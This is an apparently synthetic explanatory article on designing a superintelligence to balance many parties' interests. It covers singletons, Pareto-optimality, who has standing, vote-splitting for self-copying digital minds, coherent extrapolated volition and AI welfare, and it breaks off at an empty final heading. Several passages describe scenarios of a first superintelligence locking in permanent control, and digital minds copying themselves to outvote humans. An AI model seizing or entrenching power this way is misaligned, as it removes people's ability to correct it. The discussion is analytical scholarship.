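# Superintelligence designed to balance competing interests: the proposals and their feasibility

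## What it means for one system to balance interests

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Its builders must decide on whose behalf it will act, and the people it affects want incompatible things. Some proposals would have a single system serve many parties at once, where a party is any person, group or other being whose interests the designers intend the system to consider. When the parties' wishes conflict, the system would look for a course of action that gives weight to each of them, and most of the difficulty lies in working out what that requires.

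Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions might quickly build better ones, and economic growth might speed up by several orders of magnitude. No such system exists as of December 2026, but Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced industry insiders that superintelligence is imminent. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of the AI company OpenAI write in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, and they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

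### Why conflict matters more when one system decides

Societies have always contained conflicting interests, and they survive bad settlements partly because no settlement covers everybody, so the losers can turn elsewhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) considers a world where they can't. It defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart.

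In a world of many states, a state with a ruinous economic system loses ground to its competitors. Other states may intervene, some of its people may leave, technology arrives from abroad, and better-run societies give reformers a model to copy. A bad singleton has no competitors or outside societies, so none of these correctives works on it. Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technologies could let a singleton suppress every internal challenge and perhaps remain stable forever. A party whose interests the system neglected at the start might then never get them reconsidered.

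It is uncertain whether a single AI system could reach that position and hold it permanently, but the possibility is worth planning for. Bostrom and colleagues describe scenarios in which the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, gains so large a lead that it alone determines the future. They add that automated security and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without support from wider elites or the public. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that such a lead might arise if AI systems help to develop better AI systems, which then help to develop still better ones. The paper also notes that superintelligence might arrive slowly enough for states to adapt, and that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Some analysts it cites expect espionage to erode any advantage, and the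 political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence.

The case for taking many parties into account doesn't depend on that possibility alone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If building superintelligence carries some risk of human extinction, she bears that risk without having agreed to it. They argue that, by ordinary norms of fairness, she should also receive a share of the benefits if things go well. Because this argument depends only on the risk, it would hold even if a dozen companies built superintelligence in the same month and none came to dominate.

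*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) also proposes that AI systems become harder to align as they grow more general, spread into more settings and affect a more varied set of people. Aligning a system means making it pursue the goals its makers intended. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is relatively easy to align because its target is narrow and few people have a direct stake in how it defines success. LaCroix presents this as a claim about structure, not a theorem, but if it holds, a superintelligence whose decisions affect everyone would be among the hardest systems to align.

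### How the idea differs from its neighbours

The simplest alternative to balancing interests is a system that obeys its owner. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, call this the "single principal" case and warn that it is already very difficult. A principal is a party on whose behalf the system acts and who has a say in its design or instructions. The single principal may be one person, or a team whose members closely agree. Even if such a system works, the conflict between interests remains unresolved, because everyone else gets only what the owner chooses to give them. LaCroix argues that alignment is always alignment for somebody, so a system can serve one principal almost perfectly and still fail the people it affects. In predictive policing, for example, the neighbourhoods that live with the results have the least opportunity to correct the model. Critch and Russell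 study the harder case, in which several people, companies or states jointly build or buy one system and must decide how much it will prioritise each of them.

A different approach is to build in a fixed moral theory. A system designed to maximise total happiness, for example, would study people only to learn what makes them happy. If most of them rejected the theory, the system would count their objection only as a source of unhappiness. A system that balances interests, by contrast, treats moral convictions as part of what the parties disagree about.

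The line between these two approaches is blurred, because any rule for balancing already contains moral judgements, such as that each person counts equally. Some proposals deliberately mix the two. *Position* (2026), a paper from a workshop on pluralism in AI alignment, opposes aligning AI to aggregated human preferences, on the grounds that preferences often drive societies toward dysfunction even when they are coherent and locally legitimate. It recommends a floor that no preference can override, with competence as the goal and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints. Above the floor, people could trade off values in different ways. Somebody still has to decide what goes into the floor, and "lawfulness" will mean different things to parties who live under different laws or reject their own.

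The most direct challenge to this idea comes from people who want many AI systems that check each other. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg argues that because people's values conflict, any single superintelligence must put some values above others and so cannot be benevolent to everyone. He proposes giving each person their own superintelligent agent and letting competing interests restrain one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now.

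A design that balances interests is meant to give each party some consideration, on terms that the parties might find acceptable. It doesn't have to give every party everything it wants, which Zuckerberg is right to say no system can do. The lawyer example also leaves out the court. Two superintelligent lawyers can produce a fair result only if there is a court with rules that both sides must follow, and those rules already balance the interests of the people under them. Zuckerberg's own plan similarly requires that those who defend society against misuse of AI always hold more power than the attackers. Bostrom names other problems that a large number of independent powers may be unable to solve, including arms races and a scramble to seize resources in space.

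The two designs can also overlap. Bostrom notes that a singleton could contain many kinds of independent agents pursuing their own goals, while a superintelligence in the background did little more than guarantee security. This system would balance interests mainly by setting the limits within which people and their AI agents compete, and it would still need some principle for deciding where those limits should be.

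### Breaking the problem into steps

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, divides the technical task into three parts. Designers must first extract values by finding out what each person wants, which researchers have tried to infer from behaviour, brain scans and literature. They must then merge the values of many people into something acceptable to all, and finally encode the result in a working system. Yampolskiy assumes that some method of extraction will succeed, sets encoding aside, and concentrates on merging as the hardest of the three. He cites moral philosophy and the mathematics of voting as evidence that any merger will sacrifice somebody's interests, and proposes instead to give each person a simulated universe to suit them.

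Merging interests requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many parties' preferences into one choice or one ranking. Values that everyone shares provide little basis for such a rule. LaCroix explains that each additional person shrinks the set of things on which all agree, and with all of humanity included the set is effectively empty. The values that remain are abstract. Nearly everyone favours justice, for example, but that doesn't determine how a machine should divide a water supply. This argument doesn't rule out aggregation rules that trade one party's gain against another's loss, because they don't require the parties to want the same things.

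Before anyone can extract values, somebody must decide whose values to extract. A being has standing if it counts among these parties. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a plan for a superintelligence to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Yampolskiy notes proposals to include future people, potential people, animals and other sentient beings in CEV. No method of extracting or merging values can settle who has standing, because each method starts from a list of parties.

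There is also a political question, because a design may pass every technical test and still fail if the companies or governments able to build it prefer something else. The leaders of the main AI companies currently disagree about how much to hand over to AI. Mills reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and has suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources in ways derived from human values. But Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that he has often advocated human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, rejects any "handover" of society to AI. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and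 Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such an agreement would also affect whether anyone builds a system powerful enough to settle matters for everybody.

These questions depend on one another. A rule that counts votes needs only each party's ranking of the options, while a rule that adds up benefits needs to know how much each party gains, so the choice of merging method determines what information the designers have to collect. LaCroix also observes that including more stakeholders can make a system's objective harder to specify.

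### Utility functions and Pareto-optimality

Most formal work on merging describes each party by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number showing how much the party prefers it. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice gets 0 from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. These numbers show the strength of her preferences as well as their order. She would rather have half a cake for certain than toss a coin for a whole cake or none, because the coin toss gives her only 15 on average.

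Representing human goals with a single function is a simplification, and perhaps a severe one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people hold many, often inconsistent values, and that different situations activate different ones. On that view, no single function could capture the diversity of human goals. A function can represent someone who wants solitude on Monday and company on Friday, because the outcomes can include the day. But no assignment of numbers fits someone whose preferences contradict each other in the same situation.

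If the parties do have utility functions, it is hard to dispute that any merger should choose a Pareto-optimal outcome, one where no party can do better without another doing worse. Any other choice passes up a change that would make some party better off and none worse off. Critch and Russell extend the definition to policies with uncertain results. Principal j's expected utility under policy π, written E<sub>j</sub>(π), is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by how likely j thinks each one is. A policy π is Pareto-optimal if, for every alternative policy π′ and every principal j with E<sub>j</sub>(π′) > E<sub>j</sub>(π), some principal k has E<sub>k</sub>(π′) < E<sub>k</sub>(π).

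Suppose a superintelligence must choose one policy for three groups of equal size, A, B and C. Each number is the utility a group would get.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 100 | 2 | 18 |
| Q | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| R | 12 | 25 | 35 |

All three policies are Pareto-optimal. P is the best available policy for A, so any move away from P leaves A worse off. The same is true of Q for B and R for C. Tossing a coin between policies doesn't help either, because the chance of a worse policy lowers the average outcome for the group whose favourite the system gave up.

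The test does exclude some choices, such as a fourth policy that gave A 30, B 50 and C 8, because all three groups would do better under Q. But it does not rule out any of P, Q and R, even though P leaves B with almost nothing and R deprives A of most of what it could have had. This is because the test compares each group's numbers only with that group's other numbers. Multiplying everything in A's column by ten would not change the result. The same feature makes the test easy to accept, since nobody has to make an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that an outcome matters more to one party than to another. Choosing among the three policies requires a further principle, and the parties may disagree about that principle as much as they disagree about the policies.

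The same table shows that which policies remain in contention depends on which groups have standing. If C doesn't count, R is eliminated because A and B both do better under Q. If B doesn't count, Q is eliminated because A and C both prefer P. If A doesn't count, P is eliminated because B and C both do better under R. In each case, the eliminated policy is the favourite of the group the designers excluded.

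## Whose interests count, and how heavily

A designer who wants to favour one group can give the other groups' interests very little weight, which can have almost the same effect as excluding them. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) distinguishes whether an agent counts from how much it counts, using a function μ that gives every agent i a number from 0 to 1. An agent has standing if μ(i) is above zero, and the size of μ(i) is its weight.

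Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on which groups have standing but not on their weights, as the example of policies P, Q and R showed. Weight matters when a rule adds the groups' gains together. If the utilities in that example were on a common scale and every group counted equally, P would win with a total of 120, against 110 for Q and 72 for R. Doubling B's weight would make Q the winner, with 170 against P's 122.

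### Why the list has to come first

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers must decide who has standing before any vote takes place. A democracy can vote to widen its electorate, but only the existing electorate takes part in that vote. Women in the United States and elsewhere, for example, first gained the right to vote when men voted to grant it. Similarly, if a superintelligence asked an initial group who else should be included, the answer might depend on who was already in the group.

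A system that used moral reasoning to work out whose interests count would need a standard of good moral reasoning. The designer would have to supply that standard, and some of the parties would reject it.

Baum's point leaves open how much the first list matters. That depends largely on whether the people on a short list would extend it. For example, if an electorate of men and an electorate of women would both eventually have chosen universal suffrage, it would make little difference in the long run which one started.

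### Builders and citizens

The narrowest option is to count only the builders. In Baum's terms, someone who builds an AI system and chooses its ethics alone is the only person with standing, however generous those ethics are. His example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. One study he cites found that programming alone can change such a car's energy efficiency by 13% per mile. A car that learns only from its occupants will tend to drive in ways that save them time but worsen the air for everyone else.

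The developers of a superintelligence can fairly say that they did the work and took the financial risk. Those contributions justify a larger share of the profits more easily than they justify control over other people's futures. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think that fairness to the whole world is compatible with large private returns for developers and investors.

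A government might prefer to give priority to its own citizens' interests. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that welfare systems already generally favour citizens over foreigners who are poorer and would benefit more. This practice is easier to defend when a policy's effects mostly fall within the country's borders. But a girl in Azerbaijan runs the same risk of extinction as somebody living next door to the data centre, so the argument for compensating people for that risk applies equally to her.

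### Living humans and no one else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who proposed CEV, would consult every human alive at the time and nobody else. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the reasons in its entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. "Everyone now alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. It is also simple and includes everybody in the current political process. If others deserve concern too, living people's extrapolated wishes should include that concern, and the system would act on it.

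If nearly everyone would care about mammals after learning more and thinking longer, CEV would protect mammals without giving them a vote. If people would instead conclude that mammals matter less than some now believe, a designer who had given mammals a vote would have made a permanent mistake. Mammals' own extrapolated wishes might also be alarming. In a scenario described on Arbital, animals outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule over other animals that suffer. Animals would not need majority support among humans to be protected, because CEV is meant to account for how strongly people want something. A small group that cared intensely about animals could prevail if most others had little to gain from hurting them.

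Arbital then raises the objection that the same reasoning would justify a much shorter list, with the system consulting only the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. The system would include the rest of humanity if the contributors would want that on reflection, and if other people's wishes contained something horrible, the contributors would have avoided it. Both arguments against including mammals apply equally to strangers, so neither can justify drawing the line around living humans.

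The remaining argument is based on fairness and peace. Other people allow the project to go ahead, and they could withdraw their support or resist a group that seemed to be taking over the world, but nonhuman mammals can't do either. People who want animals protected must therefore use some of their own influence to protect them. Arbital describes this as reasonable among people who disagree.

But infants and uncontacted tribes can't resist either. Arbital includes them partly because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, and partly because they will live in the future that the system creates. However, a newborn calf or a child not yet conceived may live in that future too. Arbital adds that relatives might take offence and that exceptions would complicate the boundary. Together these reasons make a decent practical case for drawing the simplest line that includes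 everybody who might fight over the outcome, but they don't show that the beings outside it are owed any less.

Living people might also not extend their concern to others as hoped. Arbital describes a world in which 90% of humanity, even after reflection, would happily own artificial people as slaves. The slaves would have no vote, and the minority who objected would lose. Yudkowsky would give the project's contributors a veto over such a result, but this would restore some of the special standing that the boundary was supposed to deny them.

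A commenter on Arbital's page doubts that living humans are such an obvious choice. The commenter imagines Alice, who wants equal weight for each living person, and Carol, who is rich and wants weights to follow current influence. Dennis would count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count future generations. Each has an argument, and no option is so obvious that the others must accept it.

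The commenter also argues that the argument from peace counts against equal weights. If the aim is to avoid a fight, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Under equal weights, the researchers, investors and regulators who could stop the project would lose nearly all their influence. An investor who could block it today would hold one share among roughly eight billion. Weights based on current influence would give that investor a reason to cooperate, but they would also build today's inequalities into a settlement that might be permanent. The case for equal weights therefore has to rest on the moral claim that nobody is entitled to a larger say than anyone else, which people who now have a larger say may not accept.

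Even "all living humans" needs interpretation. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and democracies routinely exclude children from voting. He also asks whether to include violent psychopaths. Excluding them would require a definition of who is unfit, and ideas about madness have changed so much over the centuries that the current definition could be wrong.

### Future people, the dead and animals

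Future people could vastly outnumber the living, since Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years. Baum warns that a system that consults only the present generation could let that generation use up resources and leave its descendants to cope. He cites studies in which people value future events less than present ones. These findings apply most directly to a system that learns from how people now behave, and less to CEV, because people might care more about their descendants after thinking it through.

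Counting future people directly creates other difficulties. Nobody can consult them, so living proxies would have to speak for them. If there were a thousand future people for every living one, equal weights would leave the living with about 0.1% of the total, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on the choice of proxies. Which people will exist also depends on what the system does. Baum gives the example of posthumans, people radically altered by technology. If humanity prefers to stay as it is, posthumans may never exist unless the system already weighs their wish to exist against that preference. Population ethicists disagree about whether merely possible people can have a claim to exist.

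The dead are at least a fixed group. Arbital leaves them out on the grounds that they won't protest and that living people can include them if they think it fair. Bostrom and Shulman think one can arguably benefit dead people by carrying out their wishes. They find it very plausible that past generations should get some consideration, such as more than 1% of whatever humanity receives. This share would be guaranteed and needn't involve a vote.

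Animals could have standing on similar terms. Baum imagines robots managing livestock. If they learned their values only from farm managers, they might treat the animals worse than today's workers do, because the workers have some empathy. Robots that also took account of the animals might find gentler methods, or might conclude that they should set the animals free. A cow's behaviour can show that it is in pain, but reveals very little about how it would want the world to be run. A system could give weight to the cow's welfare without trying to extrapolate its wishes, which would avoid Arbital's scenario of ruling animals. Humans would still have to choose how much weight to give animal welfare.

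### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Digital minds, which run on computers, would make interests even harder to weigh. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from what others give up that maximising total happiness would mean sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries from super-patients, whose interests count for more because their moral status is higher than a human's.

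They describe several ways such beings could arise. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. A mind on faster hardware might also experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Designers could give it pleasures that don't fade with boredom, or preferences trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist.

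Rejecting the goal of maximising happiness doesn't solve the problem. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income open to digital minds. If everyone received the same amount and the digital population grew quickly, the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If officials spent the money wherever it did the most good, they might fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

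*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also proposes a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. A person who wants to maximise total welfare would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think that ordinary humans might rate it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because the economy would be so much larger. This is plausible for people who mainly want good lives for themselves and their families, but less so for people with strong views about what should happen in the rest of the universe, since the compromise gives nearly all of it to others.

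*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post, objects that the paper defines super-beneficiaries as individuals who gain more than any human could, but also counts the sheer number of digital minds as a way for them to arise. The difference between large numbers and large individual gains affects what a designer should do. A limit on copying would stop a crowd of ordinary digital minds from outweighing humanity, but it would do nothing about a single mind that gained a million times as much as a human from the same resources.

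### When a minority can copy itself

Suppose an electorate of 10,000 contains 9,900 humans and 100 digital minds, and the digital minds all want a policy that every human opposes. They start with 1% of the votes. If every digital mind copies itself once per round, their number doubles each round. After six rounds there are 6,400 of them, or 39% of the electorate. After seven there are 12,800, and they win with 56% of the vote without having persuaded any humans. If each round took a day, this would take a week.

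Bostrom and colleagues see three ways to respond. Society could deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or accept that voting power will go to those most able and willing to pay for copies. For the first option, they suggest giving each "clan" a fixed share of the vote, so that a voter who creates a new mind must split the vote with it. They also discuss the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to give faster minds more votes. The table applies these rules to the example, assuming that votes under Hanson's proposal are proportional to speed and that speed is proportional to hardware.

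| Voting rule | Digital minds' share after seven rounds |
|---|---:|
| One vote per mind | 56% |
| Fixed share per lineage | 1% |
| Votes by speed, with no extra hardware | 1% |
| Votes by speed, with 128 times the hardware | 56% |

Hanson's rule blocks the cheap strategy of running many slow copies, but it rewards anyone who can afford more computing power. The original 100 minds could win by running 100 times faster than the humans, without making any copies.

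Fixed shares stop the takeover, but each copy then has 1/128 of a vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept the same rule for humans who could duplicate themselves. They expect societies would accept it, because elections would otherwise go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They also propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came to exist. A rule about copying can be consistent with that principle if it applies to everyone.

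Applying vote-splitting to everybody has odd results, though. The version Bostrom and colleagues describe also splits a vote when a voter has a biological child. Ignoring the second parent, someone with one child would keep half a vote and give the child the other half, while a parent of seven would give each child an eighth. Exempting biological children would restore equality among humans, but only by treating digital minds differently because of how they came to exist. Bostrom and Shulman accept that practical reasons might sometimes justify unequal legal treatment of beings with equal moral status, and mention copies from illegal mass replication as a possible case.

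Fixed shares also preserve whatever distribution existed at the start. Digital minds that began with 1% of the vote would still have 1% if they grew to 99% of the population. Baum compares denying AIs the vote for fear of being outvoted with apartheid South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the Black majority. The copies did not choose this arrangement, even if the minds they were copied from chose to multiply under a known rule. Fixed shares also require somebody to keep track of lineages. Perrier points out that digital minds might merge as well as split, so an institution needs a rule for what counts as the same agent before it can compare anyone's welfare.

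A fixed share per lineage creates a harder problem if the system adds up welfare instead of counting votes. Each copy's pain would matter 1/128 as much as a human's, and it is hard to see why a pain should matter less because other minds feel something similar. Votes and welfare therefore seem to need separate weights. Designers could divide a lineage's votes among its copies but count every copy's suffering in full, and rely on limits on reproduction to stop the copies' claims from outweighing everybody else's. Shulman and Bostrom mention one such limit, which would require a prospective creator to post a bond large enough to meet the new mind's needs.

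Humans can also manipulate whose interests count, though more slowly. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that people could bias an AI system's conclusions by changing who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide. Setting a date after which the list of whose interests count can't change would remove this incentive from then on but strengthen it beforehand.

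### Whether AI systems have interests of their own

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wants AI to care about sentient life in general. Ojha reports in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era* that Sutskever regards this as a candidate goal, perhaps a more tractable one than loyalty to human values alone. A sentient AI might understand other beings using the same circuitry it uses to model itself, and so come to care about them. This argument is about what would be easier to build, so it doesn't settle how much each sentient being should count. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the vast majority of all minds that ever exist will be digital. If so, a system that cared equally about all sentient beings might devote most of its concern to other machines.

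In its January 2026 constitution for its AI model Claude, quoted in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026), Anthropic writes that it isn't sure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. The company also doesn't know how much weight Claude's interests warrant if it is one, but considers the question live enough to justify caution.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects this approach. He maintains that AIs have no feelings or consciousness, and that a system taught in training that it may deserve rights could become impossible to control. He says Microsoft won't adopt comparable measures (EconoTimes, *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control*, 2026). But Landymore reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (2026) that Suleyman would consider rights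 for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious.

Suleyman's worry about control would be a reason for caution even if AIs were conscious. But it would then be a reason to override their interests, not a reason to think they have none. We could also protect a system's interests without training it to insist on them, much as the law protects infants who don't know it exists.

A superintelligence would also have a conflict of interest if its own interests were among those it balanced, because it would be judging its own claim. Yampolskiy, whom Baum quotes, proposes building only machines that are "inferior by design" and have no rights. Baum replies that this could mean giving up some of the most capable and useful systems. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers may owe something to AI systems they restrict to protect the public, and could store copies of early systems and compensate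 them once the danger has passed. Such a promise would let developers keep strict control for now, but it would do little for a system that suffered in the meantime.

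## Acting on what people would want if they knew more

Once designers have a list of parties, they must decide what the system should find out about each one. The options include what a person asks for (their stated wish), what they would ask for if they understood the situation (their informed wish), and how well their life goes (their welfare). Welfare can differ from both kinds of wish.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses an example to distinguish what people ask for from what they would want if they knew more. Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his "volition".

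Knowing Fred's volition doesn't fully determine how to help him. The helper could point out the mistake, open both boxes, give him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Fred can get the diamond in each case, but he won't always know what happened, and he may care about that.

Informed wishes and welfare favour the same box in Fred's case, but they can conflict in others. In an example from Arbital, a vegetarian would enjoy pepperoni pizza more than any other kind. A system that measured welfare by enjoyment would serve the pepperoni, but one that followed informed wishes would not, because the vegetarian knows what pepperoni is and still refuses it. CEV would have a superintelligence follow the informed wishes of all of humanity at once.

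### How CEV would work

Extrapolating someone's wishes means working out what they would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky describes four of these. The first is that people would know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was. The second is that they would think faster, which includes thinking more cleverly. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week's thought.

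People would also be more like the people they wish they were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve because, he says, Steve hurts others. A system able to inspect Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that will grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together". People change one another's minds, so the system should model them together instead of working out what each would conclude alone.

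Yudkowsky also proposes three measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted: spread, muddle and distance. Spread is unpredictability, as when a system can predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. You would readily accept a short-distance wish once you heard the explanation, accept a medium-distance one only after long education and argument, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

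The system would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree, their wishes are clear and predictable, and there is no strong opposition. In Yudkowsky's example, a mild, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference among 10%, unlike in a majority vote. If each person in the minority counted eight times as much as each person in the majority, the minority would win by 80 to 60. Setting such weights requires comparing preferences between people, and Yudkowsky gives no method for doing so. Arbital suggests combining people's wishes through bargaining, as in a parliament, although a badly chosen starting point would give a spiteful minority far too much power.

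The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes were too muddled or unpredictable to extrapolate, the system would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down.

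This is only the starting procedure. The system would use it to work out what procedure people would prefer on reflection, and could then rewrite or replace itself. The programmers' version would therefore only need to be good enough for that first step. If the system found that people's extrapolated wishes were for nobody to act on those wishes, it would shut down or replace itself with something they did want.

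Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days and left the correction in the published text. He had confused describing a pleasant world to live in with describing a procedure for asking people what world they want. Rules that demand wide agreement before any large change might suit the pleasant world, but in a starting procedure they could make it too hard for people to get rid of the programmers' first attempt. He now thought that a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely, without compromise. The rules about agreement and influence could stay only if they didn't obstruct this, so a minority could no longer count on them.

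### A target for the second system

In a later account on Arbital, Yudkowsky recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align a superintelligence with a complicated goal. A CEV system would act on its own, with no fixed end to its work, and its goal would refer to itself. Even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and depends on value judgements. The programmers might first have to build a system that learns from them to understand what they mean, and then tell it to carry out CEV.

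Arbital considers it unlikely that anybody would get all this right on the first attempt. If general AI is twenty years away or less, it advises first building a system that carries out a limited task and removes the immediate danger. CEV would then be the goal of a second system. Rival groups could also agree on CEV before any of them knows who will build the first system. The agreement would hold only if the winners kept to it once they had the power to ignore it, so Arbital suggests setting up commitments or checks and balances beforehand.

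### The argument for CEV

One attraction of CEV is that it allows for moral progress. Arbital imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence with their own values, which would have included glorious death in battle. People today may hold views that their descendants would find just as misguided. Under CEV, a system would try to discover such mistakes before making them permanent. The case for trusting it to do so depends on four claims:

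1. There is a reasonably definite answer to what each person would want after extrapolation.
2. These answers overlap enough to guide a superintelligence.
3. The overlap justifies acting, even against what people now say they want.
4. The procedure is fair to people who dislike the result.

Critics have attacked every one of them.

### Whether there is a definite answer for each person

Inconsistent preferences make extrapolation harder, but not necessarily impossible. Arbital describes somebody who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits these preferences. A helper could still offer all three toppings at once and see which one the person took, or explain the inconsistency and ask what they wanted to do about it. If the answer varied with the wording of the explanation, the helper could let the person choose their own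 topping and only make sure that the pizza wasn't poisonous.

The problem is harder when a person could become several different people depending on what they learned and in what order. The philosopher David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether one idealised self could judge all the lives open to a person. Somebody who has sampled many ways of life can't also experience what it is like to be Amish and know no other, so they can only judge the Amish life as an outsider.

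Even the instruction to consider more arguments isn't neutral. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) observe that people don't all accept the same way of reasoning as correct. Many communities, for example, refuse to base present decisions on a long chain of hypotheticals. A designer who wants to know what members of such a community would conclude after hearing every argument must first decide what makes an argument good, and that decision could determine the answer.

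Yudkowsky would try to avoid imposing a standard by starting from each person's own. The system would work out how you would define wisdom if you knew more, then how that wiser version of you would define it, and so on, keeping track of how far each version had moved from the present you. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results, each the best by its own standard. He doesn't much mind which one humanity gets, as long as people would be happy living in it. But people whose values survive in only some of those results have more reason to care which one is chosen.

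Sobel also worries that an idealised self might find the real person's life so inferior that it would recommend death. A commenter on Arbital's page suggests allowing the idealised self only the knowledge and skills that the real person could gain with enough time and resources. It would then see the real person as misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know how to improve their life. This limit seems sensible, but it also rules out the more distant extrapolations, in which people who now disagree might come to agree.

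Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that people can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and have to create themselves, often in the here and now. If someone's future values depend on a choice they haven't yet made, a machine can't discover those values by examining the person more closely. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He doubts that there is a grand theory of morality to discover, and thinks people will have to settle many questions by making decisions. He says CEV should leave the options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. This answers Carlsmith's point for particular choices, but if most important questions had to be left open, there would be little left for CEV to decide.

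A definite answer might also be too hard to find. Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, says the system would have to model the beliefs, learning and social life of about eight billion people, and check each idealised person against the original. It would have no examples to learn from, because nobody has seen an extrapolated volition. Prinzing quotes Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that some guesses are easy. For example, our extrapolated wishes probably favour future people living rich and happy lives over everyone sitting on stools in a dark room in pain. Prinzing agrees but wants far more precision when so much is at stake.

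The precision the system needs depends on how much it tries to do. Yudkowsky expects it to give humanity only "emergency first aid", for which predictions about groups might be enough. For example, the system might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposal, without knowing how any one person would vote. More detailed modelling is risky because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky recognises that forbidding such simulations could bias the results or prevent the extrapolation from starting.

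### How far people's wishes would overlap

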